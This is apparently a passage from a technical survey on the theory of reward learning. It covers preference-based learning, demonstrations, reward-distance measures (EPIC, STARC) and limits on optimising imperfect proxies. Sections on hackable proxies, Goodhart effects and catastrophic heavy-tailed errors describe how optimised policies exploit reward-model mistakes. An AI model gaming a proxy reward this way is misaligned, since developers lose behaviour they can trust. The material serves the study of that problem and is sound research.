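Suppose the dimension d is finite. The learner takes two random responses to each training prompt and keeps the pair if one is good and the other bad. From these mixed pairs it learns a rule that predicts which response is good. The possible rules form a class with VC dimension d, because choosing either order for a pair is the same as giving it either of two labels. The rules are undefined for pairs with two good or two bad responses, but an earlier theorem shows that a finite VC dimension is enough to learn partial rules too.

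For a new prompt, the learner holds a tournament. It compares every pair of candidates, gives the winner of each comparison a point, and returns the candidate with the most points. Suppose 4 of 19 candidates are good, and the rule picks the good one in every pair of one good and one bad candidate. Each good candidate then beats all 15 bad ones, so it has at least 15 points. A bad candidate loses to every good one and can beat at most the other 14 bad ones. The candidate with the most points must therefore be good, whatever the results of the remaining pairs.

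The tournament can fail if there is no good candidate or if the rule gets a mixed pair wrong. The proof allows a probability of ε/2 for each. To make a good candidate likely enough, it takes k of at least log(2/ε)/γ, which gives 19 candidates for γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05. These form 171 pairs, so the rule may be wrong on at most 0.025/171 of random pairs, or about one in 6,800. Learning such an accurate rule takes on the order of

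m = (k²/ε) · (d + log(1/δ))

training prompts, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here k²/ε is 7,220, so a dimension of 10 contributes about 72,000 prompts. If γ falls to 0.1, k rises to 37 and k²/ε to about 27,400. A worse reference policy thus increases the cost of training as well as the number of candidates.

The procedure uses only two marks per training prompt, so a developer could leave the other 17 responses unmarked. A judge who compared the two responses without error and could declare a tie would provide the same information. Hanneke, Wang and Xu conjecture that one marked response per prompt might also be enough.

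### When no amount of data is enough

The alignment dimension is infinite if there are infinitely many prompts with two responses each and any choice of one good response per prompt is a possible reward. In that case, the marks for one prompt give no information about any other.

More generally, if the dimension is infinite, then for any m and k the class shatters some set of at least 4mk² pairs. For m = 1,000 and k = 19, that is about 1.4 million pairs. Let a coin toss decide which response in each pair is good, and let the reference policy draw evenly from all the responses, so that half of those it draws are good on average. The training data contain at most mk responses, so they reveal which response is good in at most mk pairs. A new candidate belongs to one of these pairs with probability at most 1/(4k), so all k candidates come from unseen pairs with probability at least 3/4. In that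 case the learner picks a bad response half the time, so its average error is at least 3/8. A larger m doesn't help, because the class also shatters larger sets.

For a finite dimension, the same argument shows only that m must exceed d/(4k²) to avoid such errors. This lower bound is far below the number of prompts the tournament uses, and the best possible rate is still unknown.

### Why scoring first and choosing later can fail

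Hanneke, Wang and Xu show that an obvious alternative to the tournament, fitting a good/bad reward to the training marks and then picking a candidate that it accepts, can fail even when the alignment dimension is 0. In one of their examples, each of infinitely many prompts has a standard response, which every reward accepts, and an alternative, which a reward may accept or reject independently on each prompt. The VC dimension is infinite, yet the learner needs no training data. It picks the standard response if that is among the candidates, and otherwise picks the alternative, which must then be good if any candidate is.

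Now suppose the alternative is always bad. A fitted reward can match every training mark and still give both responses a score of 1 on all new prompts, so it provides no reason to choose the good one.

Another example rules out every method that settles on a good/bad reward before seeing the new candidates. Each prompt has 101 possible responses, ordered from most cautious to most daring. All responses up to some cut-off are good, and the cut-off varies unpredictably between prompts. The reference policy produces only the most daring good response and the one just beyond it, equally often. Picking the more cautious candidate always gives a good response if there is one. But a learner using a good/bad reward has to guess the cut-off for every new prompt in advance. If it uses a single cut-off, the reward nearly always rates both candidates the same, and the learner chooses between them at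 random. More complicated good/bad rewards do no better, so when the candidates include both a good and a bad response, the learner picks the bad one about half the time.

A graded score that falls as responses become more daring would solve this example. It remains open whether fitting a graded reward first would work for every learnable class.

Pessimism, which Zhu and colleagues used to learn from a fixed set of comparisons, solves both examples. The learner considers every reward that both fits the training data and accepts at least one of the new candidates, then picks a candidate that all these rewards accept. To make this method fail, Hanneke, Wang and Xu return to the standard response and the alternative, but swap their roles on one unknown prompt, where the alternative is always good and the standard response may be bad. For a new prompt, some of the remaining rewards accept only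 the standard response and others accept only the alternative, so the pessimistic learner rejects both.

The alignment dimension of this class is 1, because a reward can reverse the usual order on any one prompt but not on two. A learner can succeed by choosing the standard response unless the training data show an exception. The data will probably show the exceptional prompt unless it is rare, in which case missing it does little harm.

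### Learning from correct answers alone

Developers often have no labels for bad responses. In supervised fine-tuning, for example, they train a model on one correct answer per prompt. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for a finite class of rewards. Its learner generates its own answers, so it doesn't depend on a reference policy, and it receives no feedback on whether those answers are correct.

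The usual method, maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated answers, can fail here. Suppose 101 answers to a question are acceptable under the true reward and 100 are acceptable under a rival reward, but only one is acceptable under both. The demonstrator always gives that one. If the developer assumes that demonstrators choose uniformly at random among acceptable answers, the rival fits better, because it gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/101. A model that chooses uniformly at random from the rival's acceptable answers is wrong 99% of the time, no matter how many demonstrations it is trained on.

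Joshi and colleagues instead give each reward a weight of 1. The learner chooses the answer for which the rewards that accept it have the largest total weight. After each demonstration, it discards the rewards that reject the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the learner's answer. The total weight of all the rewards never rises, because the rewards that accepted the learner's answer had at least as much weight as those that accepted the demonstrated one. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true reward, which can't exceed the total, so with 1,024 rewards the learner can make at most 10 mistakes, while a plain majority vote among the remaining rewards can make 511.

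The bound is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rewards, which is still large for a neural network. A reward model with 6 billion 32-bit parameters could make up to 192 billion mistakes under this bound.

If demonstrators make mistakes, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, proved that the rate is 1/ε again if the learner may give two or more answers and only the best one counts. Suppose one of two answers is right and the demonstrator gives it 52% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,700 demonstrations are enough to identify the more common answer with 95% confidence. A learner that returns both answers needs no demonstrations, but someone still has to choose between them, which is the problem the tournament addresses.

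For infinite classes, correct demonstrations may not give the learner enough information. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every question has the same three possible answers. Under all but one of the rewards, answer 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. Under the remaining reward, only 2 and 3 are correct. If the learner saw all the correct answers to a single question, it would know whether it could safely answer 1 from then on.

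But a demonstrator may never show answer 1, and the learner then sees the same mixture of 2s and 3s in both cases. It may always be wrong if it always answers 1, and wrong half the time if it answers 2 or 3. On new questions, the best it can do is answer 1 a third of the time, which gives an error rate of one third in either case. The alignment dimension of this class is infinite too, because 2 and 3 can be ranked either way on every question and a reference policy might never produce 1.

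Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues give an exact test for whether a class of rewards can be learned from demonstrations when each question has at most ℓ correct answers. The test combines every group of up to ℓ + 1 rewards in the class into a new reward that, wherever the group has accepted answers in common, accepts only those answers. The original class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when a learner given full lists of correct answers could learn the class of combined rewards. The number of demonstrations needed to reach error ε can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, so with ℓ = 3, halving the error can require eight times as many.

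Without a limit on the number of correct answers, no dimension based only on finite parts of a class can determine which classes are learnable from demonstrations. The alignment dimension is also based on finite parts, but it needs no such limit because choosing among sampled candidates reduces to comparing two at a time.

### When no reward in the class is right

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies an online version of the problem, in which an adversary picks the questions one at a time and every wrong answer counts as a mistake. After each round, the learner sees one correct answer, and it may also learn whether its own answer was right or see the full list of correct answers. If the true reward lies in the class, each of these three kinds of feedback has its own dimension, which equals the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner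 can guarantee. For a finite class, all three dimensions are at most the base-2 logarithm of the class's size.

The type of feedback matters more when no reward in the class is right. Pour and colleagues give an example with one question, three possible answers and three rewards, each accepting a different pair of answers. In each round the demonstrator shows one of the three answers at random, and the learner chooses each answer a third of the time. Suppose answers 2 and 3 are both correct when the demonstrator shows either one, and only answer 1 is correct when the demonstrator shows 1. The reward that accepts 2 and 3 is wrong about the correct set in a third of the rounds, while the learner answers wrongly in four ninths.

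The excess of one ninth never shrinks. The learner can't avoid it by favouring one answer, because the adversary can give that answer the role that 1 plays here. If the learner also finds out whether each of its answers was right, its excess mistakes per round can shrink to zero. If it sees the full list of correct answers each round, it can keep the expected total excess below 1.6 for this class, however long the game lasts.

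### What the assumptions exclude

The theorem of Hanneke, Wang and Xu applies only when the true reward lies in the class and every mark is correct. A single wrong mark could rule out the true reward.

Rewards that only label an answer good or bad suit tasks with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. They don't distinguish an adequate answer from an excellent one, or a harmless error from a catastrophic one. Guarantees exist for graded rewards that are weighted sums of known features, but there is no corresponding characterisation for general classes of graded rewards learned from preferences.

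The reference policy must also be able to produce a good answer to almost every prompt. If it never produces one for 10% of prompts, no choice of k and m can reduce the error below 10%. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts on some prompts, the bound for ε = 0.05 requires about 3.7 million candidates per prompt.

Finally, the theorem does not bound computing time. Comparing 171 pairs is quick, but learning the comparison rule may be slow. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) constructs a class with VC dimension 1 that a learner with unlimited computing time can learn from about 1/ε examples. Under standard assumptions about hard computational problems, fast algorithms need many more examples. If each prompt has two responses and a rule from that class determines which one is good, the alignment dimension is also 1, and learning to choose the good one is as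 hard as learning the rule.

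## When a learned reward is close enough to the true one

A reward fitted to finite data will almost always differ from the true one. The difference matters only if optimising the fitted reward leads to worse behaviour, so a useful measure of closeness must bound how much true reward a system can lose by optimising the fitted one.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set the strictest standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone (true reward 1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2). A proxy that rewards the attic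 and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, because any rise in proxy reward adds at least 1 to the true reward, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1.

That exception disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, which gives a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. If it instead always cleans the attic and never the kitchen, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every random policy is available, a proxy is hackable in this way unless it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

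We can show why geometrically with three responses. A, B and C again have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and we write each reward function as a vector with one entry per response. Changing the policy moves probability between responses without changing the total, so only differences between rewards matter, and we can subtract the mean from each vector. The true reward already has mean zero, so it stays (1, 0, −1). A proxy that scores A at 1 and the others at 0 becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is at an angle of 30° to the true reward.

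A change of policy is a third arrow in the same plane, and it raises a reward if it lies within 90° of that reward's arrow. The changes that raise the proxy fill a half-plane, and those in a 30° wedge of it lower the true reward. For example, switching from "always B" to 40% A and 60% C raises the proxy from 0 to 0.4 but lowers the true reward from 0 to −0.2. A policy that gives every response some probability can move in any direction, so hacking is impossible only if the two rewards' arrows point the same way.

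The argument also applies to tasks with many steps. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to collect it, and small changes to the policy can move these counts in every direction the environment allows. The argument still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because changes within either set can still move the counts in all of these directions.

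When the set of policies is finite, the gaps between policies leave room to rotate the proxy's arrow away from the true one without reversing any pair. If the only choices are always A, always B and always C, we can rotate it by up to 30°. At 30°, B and C tie, and beyond that C overtakes B. The proxy at 30° is unhackable on this set, though it isn't equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues used the same rotation to prove that such a proxy exists for every true reward and every finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts.

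Training usually moves through a continuous range of policies, so learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. But the definition counts even the tiniest reversal and includes behaviour that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing it by either ignoring reversals that lower the true reward by less than some ε or measuring the share of policies that the proxy puts in the wrong order. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

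### Low test error and high regret

Developers usually test a proxy by its average error on responses like those in the training data. Suppose the reference policy gives A 19.9% of the time, B 80% and C 0.1%. The proxy is right about A and B but scores C at 3 instead of −1, so its mean absolute error is only 0.004. A test on 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no C, and only 0.2% of random pairs include one. Yet a system that picks the response with the highest proxy score always picks C, and its regret is 2, the largest possible.

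If a proxy ranks a response at least as high as the best one, although it is worse by Δ, the proxy's errors on the two responses must add up to at least Δ. Its mean absolute error is then at least pΔ, where p is the probability of the rarer response, so an error below pΔ rules out this mistake. In the example, an error below 0.002 would rule out choosing C. This requirement can't realistically be met for long answers. If each word of a 100-word answer had ten equally likely alternatives, p would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and no test could detect errors that small.

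*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves general versions of both points. If the data give every state and action some probability, then for any limit on regret, a low enough test error guarantees that regret stays within it. But for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions allow a proxy to achieve that error and still lead to high regret. This is possible whenever some bad policy keeps to situations that make up a tiny share of the data. A proxy can rate those situations far too highly while barely raising its average error, so that the bad policy scores best under the proxy.

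They showed that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. With a KL penalty, the example above gives these results:

| Price β | Share of C after training | True reward lost through the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 1.80 |

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact formula for this loss, in which the error on each response appears as exp(error/β). For an error of 4, that factor is 55 at β = 1 and about 8.9 million at β = 0.25. The factor also grows fast enough to outweigh a response's rarity. If C were ten times rarer, its error could be 40 with the same average error, and C would take nearly all the probability even at β = 1.

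Bounding the rewards restores some protection. If all scores lie within a range of 4, then at β = 1 no response can become more than 55 times as likely as under the reference policy. For bounded rewards and a fixed β, Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the loss is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. The constant depends on β, so a test error that is safe under a strong penalty may be far too high under a weak one.

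Benchmarks for reward models usually report accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's prompts and responses differ from those in training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), for example, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with how well language models performed after training with each reward model, whereas accuracy on examples from the training prompts predicted that performance much better.

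### EPIC: comparing two rewards directly

Another way to check a proxy is to train a policy on it and observe the behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can hide a mistake. If a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst and the proxy ranks them A, C, B, the policy still chooses A. If A later becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the worst outcome for the user.

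Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), needs no trained policy. It has three steps:

1. **Remove shaping.** Replace each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws. Any potential shaping cancels out.
2. **Normalise.** Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, which makes their scales irrelevant.
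3. **Measure.** The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues proved that optimising the proxy instead of the true reward R costs at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is a coverage constant, the largest factor by which either reward's best policy makes a transition more likely than the chosen distribution does. The bound applies even to environments that the developer has never seen, provided K covers them.

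The bound can be very loose. In the three-state task with two actions, γ = 0.9 and evenly weighted transitions, K could be as high as 18. With that K and ‖R‖₂ = 0.5, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require an EPIC distance of about 0.00007. Using EPIC distance also doesn't remove the problem of rare responses. If we weight A, B and C by the reference policy in the 0.1% example, the distance is a modest 0.16, but K is 1,000 because the proxy's best policy always answers C.

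### STARC: bounds from both sides

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that ‖R‖₂ is the wrong scale for judging a loss in return. Rewards can be large even when the best and worst policies differ by only 0.1 in return, and a policy that loses 0.1 is then the worst possible. EPIC also doesn't remove differences due to S′-redistribution, so it can assign a nonzero distance to rewards that order every policy the same way. An earlier refinement, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to prioritize physically possible transitions, but impossible ones can still affect its result.

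Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances for a particular environment, again with three steps:

1. **Remove shaping and redistribution.** One method fixes any policy π and replaces R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over next states S′. Here V is the value of following π. The result is how much better the action is than what π does on average.
2. **Normalise.** Divide the resulting vector by its length.
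3. **Measure.** Take half the distance between the two normalised vectors.

Rewards with the same ordering of policies have a distance of 0, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. Perpendicular ones have a distance of 0.71. (*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* gives 0.5 for this case, but half the distance between perpendicular vectors of length 1 is 0.71.)

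In the three-state task, suppose π picks between the two actions at each choice with equal probability. Step 1 turns the true reward into 0.0375 for answering at once, −0.0375 for searching, 0.5 for using a source and −0.5 for ignoring it. For the altered reward that gives 0.9 for ignoring a source, step 1 produces −0.064, 0.064, 0.05 and −0.05 for the same four actions. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.47.

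The distance is large even though the two rewards have the same best policy, because STARC compares all policies. Under the altered reward, a policy that searches and ignores the source has a value of 0.305. So does a policy that answers at once 30% of the time and otherwise searches and uses any source it finds. Their true values are −0.1 and 0.305, respectively. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore leaves the altered reward unchanged but loses 90% of the range of true values (−0.1 to 0.35).

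Skalse and colleagues proved that STARC distances limit such losses from both sides. Let J₁ be the value of a policy under the true reward, J₂ its value under the proxy, and d the distance. Whenever the proxy rates π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d.

Some such pair also loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d. The positive constants U and L depend on the environment and the chosen STARC distance, but not on the two rewards. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small.

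Both bounds follow from the geometry of the arrows. The visit counts of all policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. If the angle θ between the rewards is at most 90°, the most damaging direction that doesn't lower the proxy is perpendicular to the proxy's arrow. Moving that way lowers the true reward in proportion to sin θ. The shape's finite width limits how far any change of policy can go, which gives the upper bound. The shape also has volume, so there is always room to move some distance in the damaging direction, which gives the lower bound. With the 30° proxy from before, switching from B to C leaves the proxy unchanged and loses 1 out of a range of 2, a fraction equal to sin 30°.

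Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors, but these factors matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with actual regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance, and 0.87 for a STARC distance that added up absolute differences instead of squares.

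### What the guarantee needs

The constant U can be very large when there are many possible responses. Suppose a prompt has a million responses, half with a true reward of 1 and half with 0, and the proxy's only mistake is to score one bad response at 1.1. The distance defined above is about 0.001, yet a system that picks the top-scoring response loses the whole range of true reward. A STARC distance based on the largest single difference would be high, but a developer would have to find that one response to compute it.

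The guarantee also applies only to the environment used to compute the distance. A reward learned from ideal noisily rational demonstrations has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward in the training environment, but Skalse and Abate proved that a tiny change in the transition probabilities can raise the distance to 1, the maximum.

Developers can estimate a STARC distance from sampled transitions, so they don't need an explicit model of the new environment. But the estimates may be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. They attribute the error to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute differences. The estimates still put the tested rewards in the expected order, so a developer could use them to help choose between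 proxies, but not to certify that a proxy is close to the true reward.

The hardest requirement to meet is a bound on the distance to the true reward, because nobody can write the true reward down. Gleave and colleagues note that one trusted stand-in for it would be enough to assess many proxies. Someone must still bound the stand-in's own distance from the true reward. If that distance is at most 0.05, a proxy within 0.1 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward.

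Under the assumptions of Zhu and colleagues, comparison data can do this if the comparisons cover every feature of the responses well. Without such coverage, the data may reveal little. In the 0.1% example, the STARC distance is 0.91, but only judgements of C would show it.

Even for the compared pairs, the data may not determine the size of the error. When every judge prefers the same response, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the fitted gap grows, so the data set no upper limit on the gap. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that the difference between proxy and true reward can be unbounded even when training has minimised this loss perfectly, though part of that difference may be the harmless constant for each prompt. A perfect fit can also be far from the true reward if the judges are wrong. For the judges who were impressed by length, the arrow of the fitted rewards (1 for A, 0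 for B and 2 for C) is 120° from the true one, a STARC distance of 0.87.

### Stronger and weaker distances

Skalse asks for alternatives to STARC, both more and less demanding. A more demanding distance would be small only if two rewards order policies similarly in every environment, so its guarantee would still hold if the environment changed. EPIC comes close, but it gives a nonzero distance between the two rewards that swap 1 and 0.1 between next states, although they order policies identically whatever the transition probabilities. Avoiding this requires an exact condition for two rewards to agree in every environment, which is still missing for general rewards. The more demanding distance also couldn't have a lower bound on regret like STARC's in every environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random whatever the system does, and rewards depend only on the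 state, all policies are equally good and even opposite rewards cause no regret.

A weaker distance would compare only the best policies, so the altered reward in the three-state task would be at distance 0 from the true one. The known conditions for two rewards to share their best policies in a given environment are messy. No condition has been proved for sharing them in every environment, but Skalse conjectures that this happens exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way in every environment, apart from cases where the best policies don't depend on the transition probabilities.

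One such exception occurs when every state offers an action that earns 0 and all other actions incur penalties. The best policies then avoid every penalty, regardless of size. A learned reward that swaps a penalty of 1 with one of 100 therefore has the same best policies as the true reward, but a system trained on it that falls short of the best policy may accept the true penalty of 100 to avoid the true penalty of 1.

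## How far an imperfect reward can safely be optimised

Almost every learned reward is hackable, but optimising one can still raise the true reward until the policy starts producing responses that the learned reward overrates. Theorists therefore study how much optimisation is guaranteed not to lower the true reward below its level under the reference policy.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

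*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall as training optimises a proxy. Suppose a policy starts by giving answers A, B and C equally often. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, but the proxy scores them 1, 2 and 0. After subtracting each reward's mean, the two reward vectors are 60° apart. Training raises the proxy fastest by moving probability from C to B, which increases the average true reward from 0 to 1/3. Once C has no probability left, training can raise the proxy further only by moving probability from A to B, which brings the average true reward back down to 0.

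The same thing happens in tasks with many steps, where the visit counts of all policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside the solid and follows the proxy's arrow, so the true reward rises at first if that arrow is less than 90° from the true reward's arrow. When the path hits a face, it turns to follow the face. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, and it may eventually point more than 90° away from the true reward's arrow, which makes the true reward fall.

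This suggests a rule for stopping early. Suppose the developer knows that the true arrow lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. A change of policy within 90° − θ of the proxy's arrow can't lower the true reward. For any wider angle, some reward that is still within θ of the proxy would fall. Training should therefore stop before the first change for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ · (length of the proxy's arrow).

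In the example, the arrow has length 1.41 and θ is 60°, so the threshold is 1.22. The move from C to B gains 1.41 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, but the move from A to B gains only 0.71. Training therefore stops where the true reward is highest on this path.

If training always takes the steepest route, the gain per unit of distance never rises along the path, so once one change fails the stopping rule's test, every later change would fail it too. The stopping point therefore has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. With a less regular training method, the rule may stop too soon, but it still prevents the true reward from falling.

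Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of small simulated tasks and rewards. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule has to prevent a fall for every reward within θ, and most of those would have kept rising. The rule also needs estimates of the visit counts and a valid bound on θ. If the true angle is larger than the developer thinks, the rule may do no better than unrestrained optimisation.

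### What a KL limit ensures

Developers of language models usually limit the KL divergence from the reference policy instead. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of d means that no set of responses gains or loses more than √(d/2) in probability. With d = 0.02 this is 0.1, so if the true reward lies between −1 and 1, its average can fall by at most 0.2. The limit doesn't guarantee any improvement, however, and if very large errors in the proxy are not rare enough, the average proxy reward can still rise without bound.

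Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose that chance is 1/t³ under the reference policy. A new policy could give responses with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred, instead of one time in a billion. This raises the average proxy reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the reference policy. If the new policy instead gives responses with errors above a million one time in 100,000, the proxy gain is still about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. The new policy then almost always behaves like the reference policy, so a bounded or light-tailed true reward barely changes.

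This result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward. It proves that such policies exist within any KL limit, though training won't necessarily find them.

When the errors in a reward have light tails, a policy can't raise the average error much without moving far from the reference policy. For example, if the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), raising the average error by 10 takes a KL divergence of at least 7.6. Suppose the error X is also independent of the true reward V. KL-regularised training multiplies each response's probability by e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), apart from normalisation, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. Because X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, which ends up the same as if training had optimised the true reward alone. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward then grows without limit as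 β approaches 0, provided V has no upper limit.

Light tails are not enough without independence. In one of their examples, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is 0 for very good and very bad responses but has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1. Among responses with a proxy reward above 6, mediocre ones with lucky errors outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one. As the threshold rises, the average true reward approaches 1 and goes no higher. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but responses with V near 1 need the smallest errors to pass, so they dominate.)

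Real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in proxy reward, at a KL divergence of 13.

Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that language models trained against small reward models eventually got worse by a gold-standard measure. Light-tailed errors that are independent of a response's quality can't produce that decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depend on quality, with the most overrated responses tending to be worse than average, though they can't rule out heavier tails in the models that Gao's group used.

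### When errors depend on quality

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and worked out two cases. They model optimisation as keeping only responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold m. In the first case the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For large m, the average true reward of the responses kept is about

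m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1.5, this is 1.25m. Swapping the two variances gives −0.25m, so stricter selection makes the responses worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for a > b, which guarantees a positive coefficient. More generally, the coefficient has the same sign as a + c, the covariance between proxy and true reward. So in the Gaussian case, any proxy that is positively correlated with the true reward helps, however strict the selection.

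The second case shows how much this depends on normality. The true reward has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors occur mainly on bad responses. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², responses with a proxy reward above 100 have an average true reward of about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001. Lighter tails make the outcome worse here because a response has to be worse before a large error becomes likely. The two cases show that knowing how heavy the tails are isn't enough to predict the outcome, though they don't amount to a general theorem.

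### A guarantee for correlated proxies

A positive correlation can still give a guarantee for any distribution if the policy stays close enough to the reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive it as follows. Subtract from each reward its average under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the results z for the true reward and ẑ for the proxy, and let r > 0 be their correlation under the reference policy. The proxy then splits into two parts:

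ẑ = r · z + e.

The residual e has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. Under a new policy π its mean can change, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the change is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which equals the coverage measure from earlier minus 1. Writing g for the proxy gain in standard deviations, we get

true gain ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) · χ²))/r,

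also in standard deviations. The true reward is certain to improve once g exceeds √((1 − r²) · χ²).

With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the threshold is √0.19, or about 0.44. A policy that draws only from the higher-scoring half of the reference policy's responses has this divergence. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, the policy's proxy gain is 0.80, so the true reward must rise by at least (0.80 − 0.44)/0.9 = 0.40 standard deviations.

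Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r:

true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

This turns positive at the same threshold but guarantees more above it. For r = 0.9 and normally distributed scores, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Share of responses kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Threshold | Guaranteed true gain (2024 bound) | Guaranteed true gain (2026 bound) |
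|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Top tenth | 9 | 1.75 | 1.31 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Top twentieth | 19 | 2.06 | 1.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Top hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | 4.34 | None | None |

The condition for a guaranteed improvement is another form of the early-stopping rule. If we weight responses by how often the reference policy gives them, r is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards, √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle, and √χ² is the distance from the reference policy. Karwowski and colleagues apply their test to each change along the training path, whereas the correlation bound compares the final policy with the reference policy.

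Both correlation bounds require that the policy never gives a response the reference policy couldn't give, because the correlation doesn't cover such responses. The bounds may also be too conservative to be useful. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but their bound never becomes positive.

Estimating r is a bigger practical problem. In the earlier example with a rare bad response, the reference policy gives A 19.9% of the time, B 80% and C 0.1%, and the proxy overrates C at 3. The correlation is 0.95. But a sample of 500 responses would probably contain no C, and the correlation would then appear to be 1. The bound's threshold would drop to 0, and a policy that always answers C would seem to meet it.

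### Chi-squared limits and KL limits

With the correct r, the bound handles this example well. Always answering A has a proxy gain of 1.95 standard deviations, above its threshold of 0.62. Always answering C has a larger gain, 6.8, but its χ² of 999 raises its threshold to 9.7. The two policies differ far less in KL divergence (1.6 and 6.9) than in χ².

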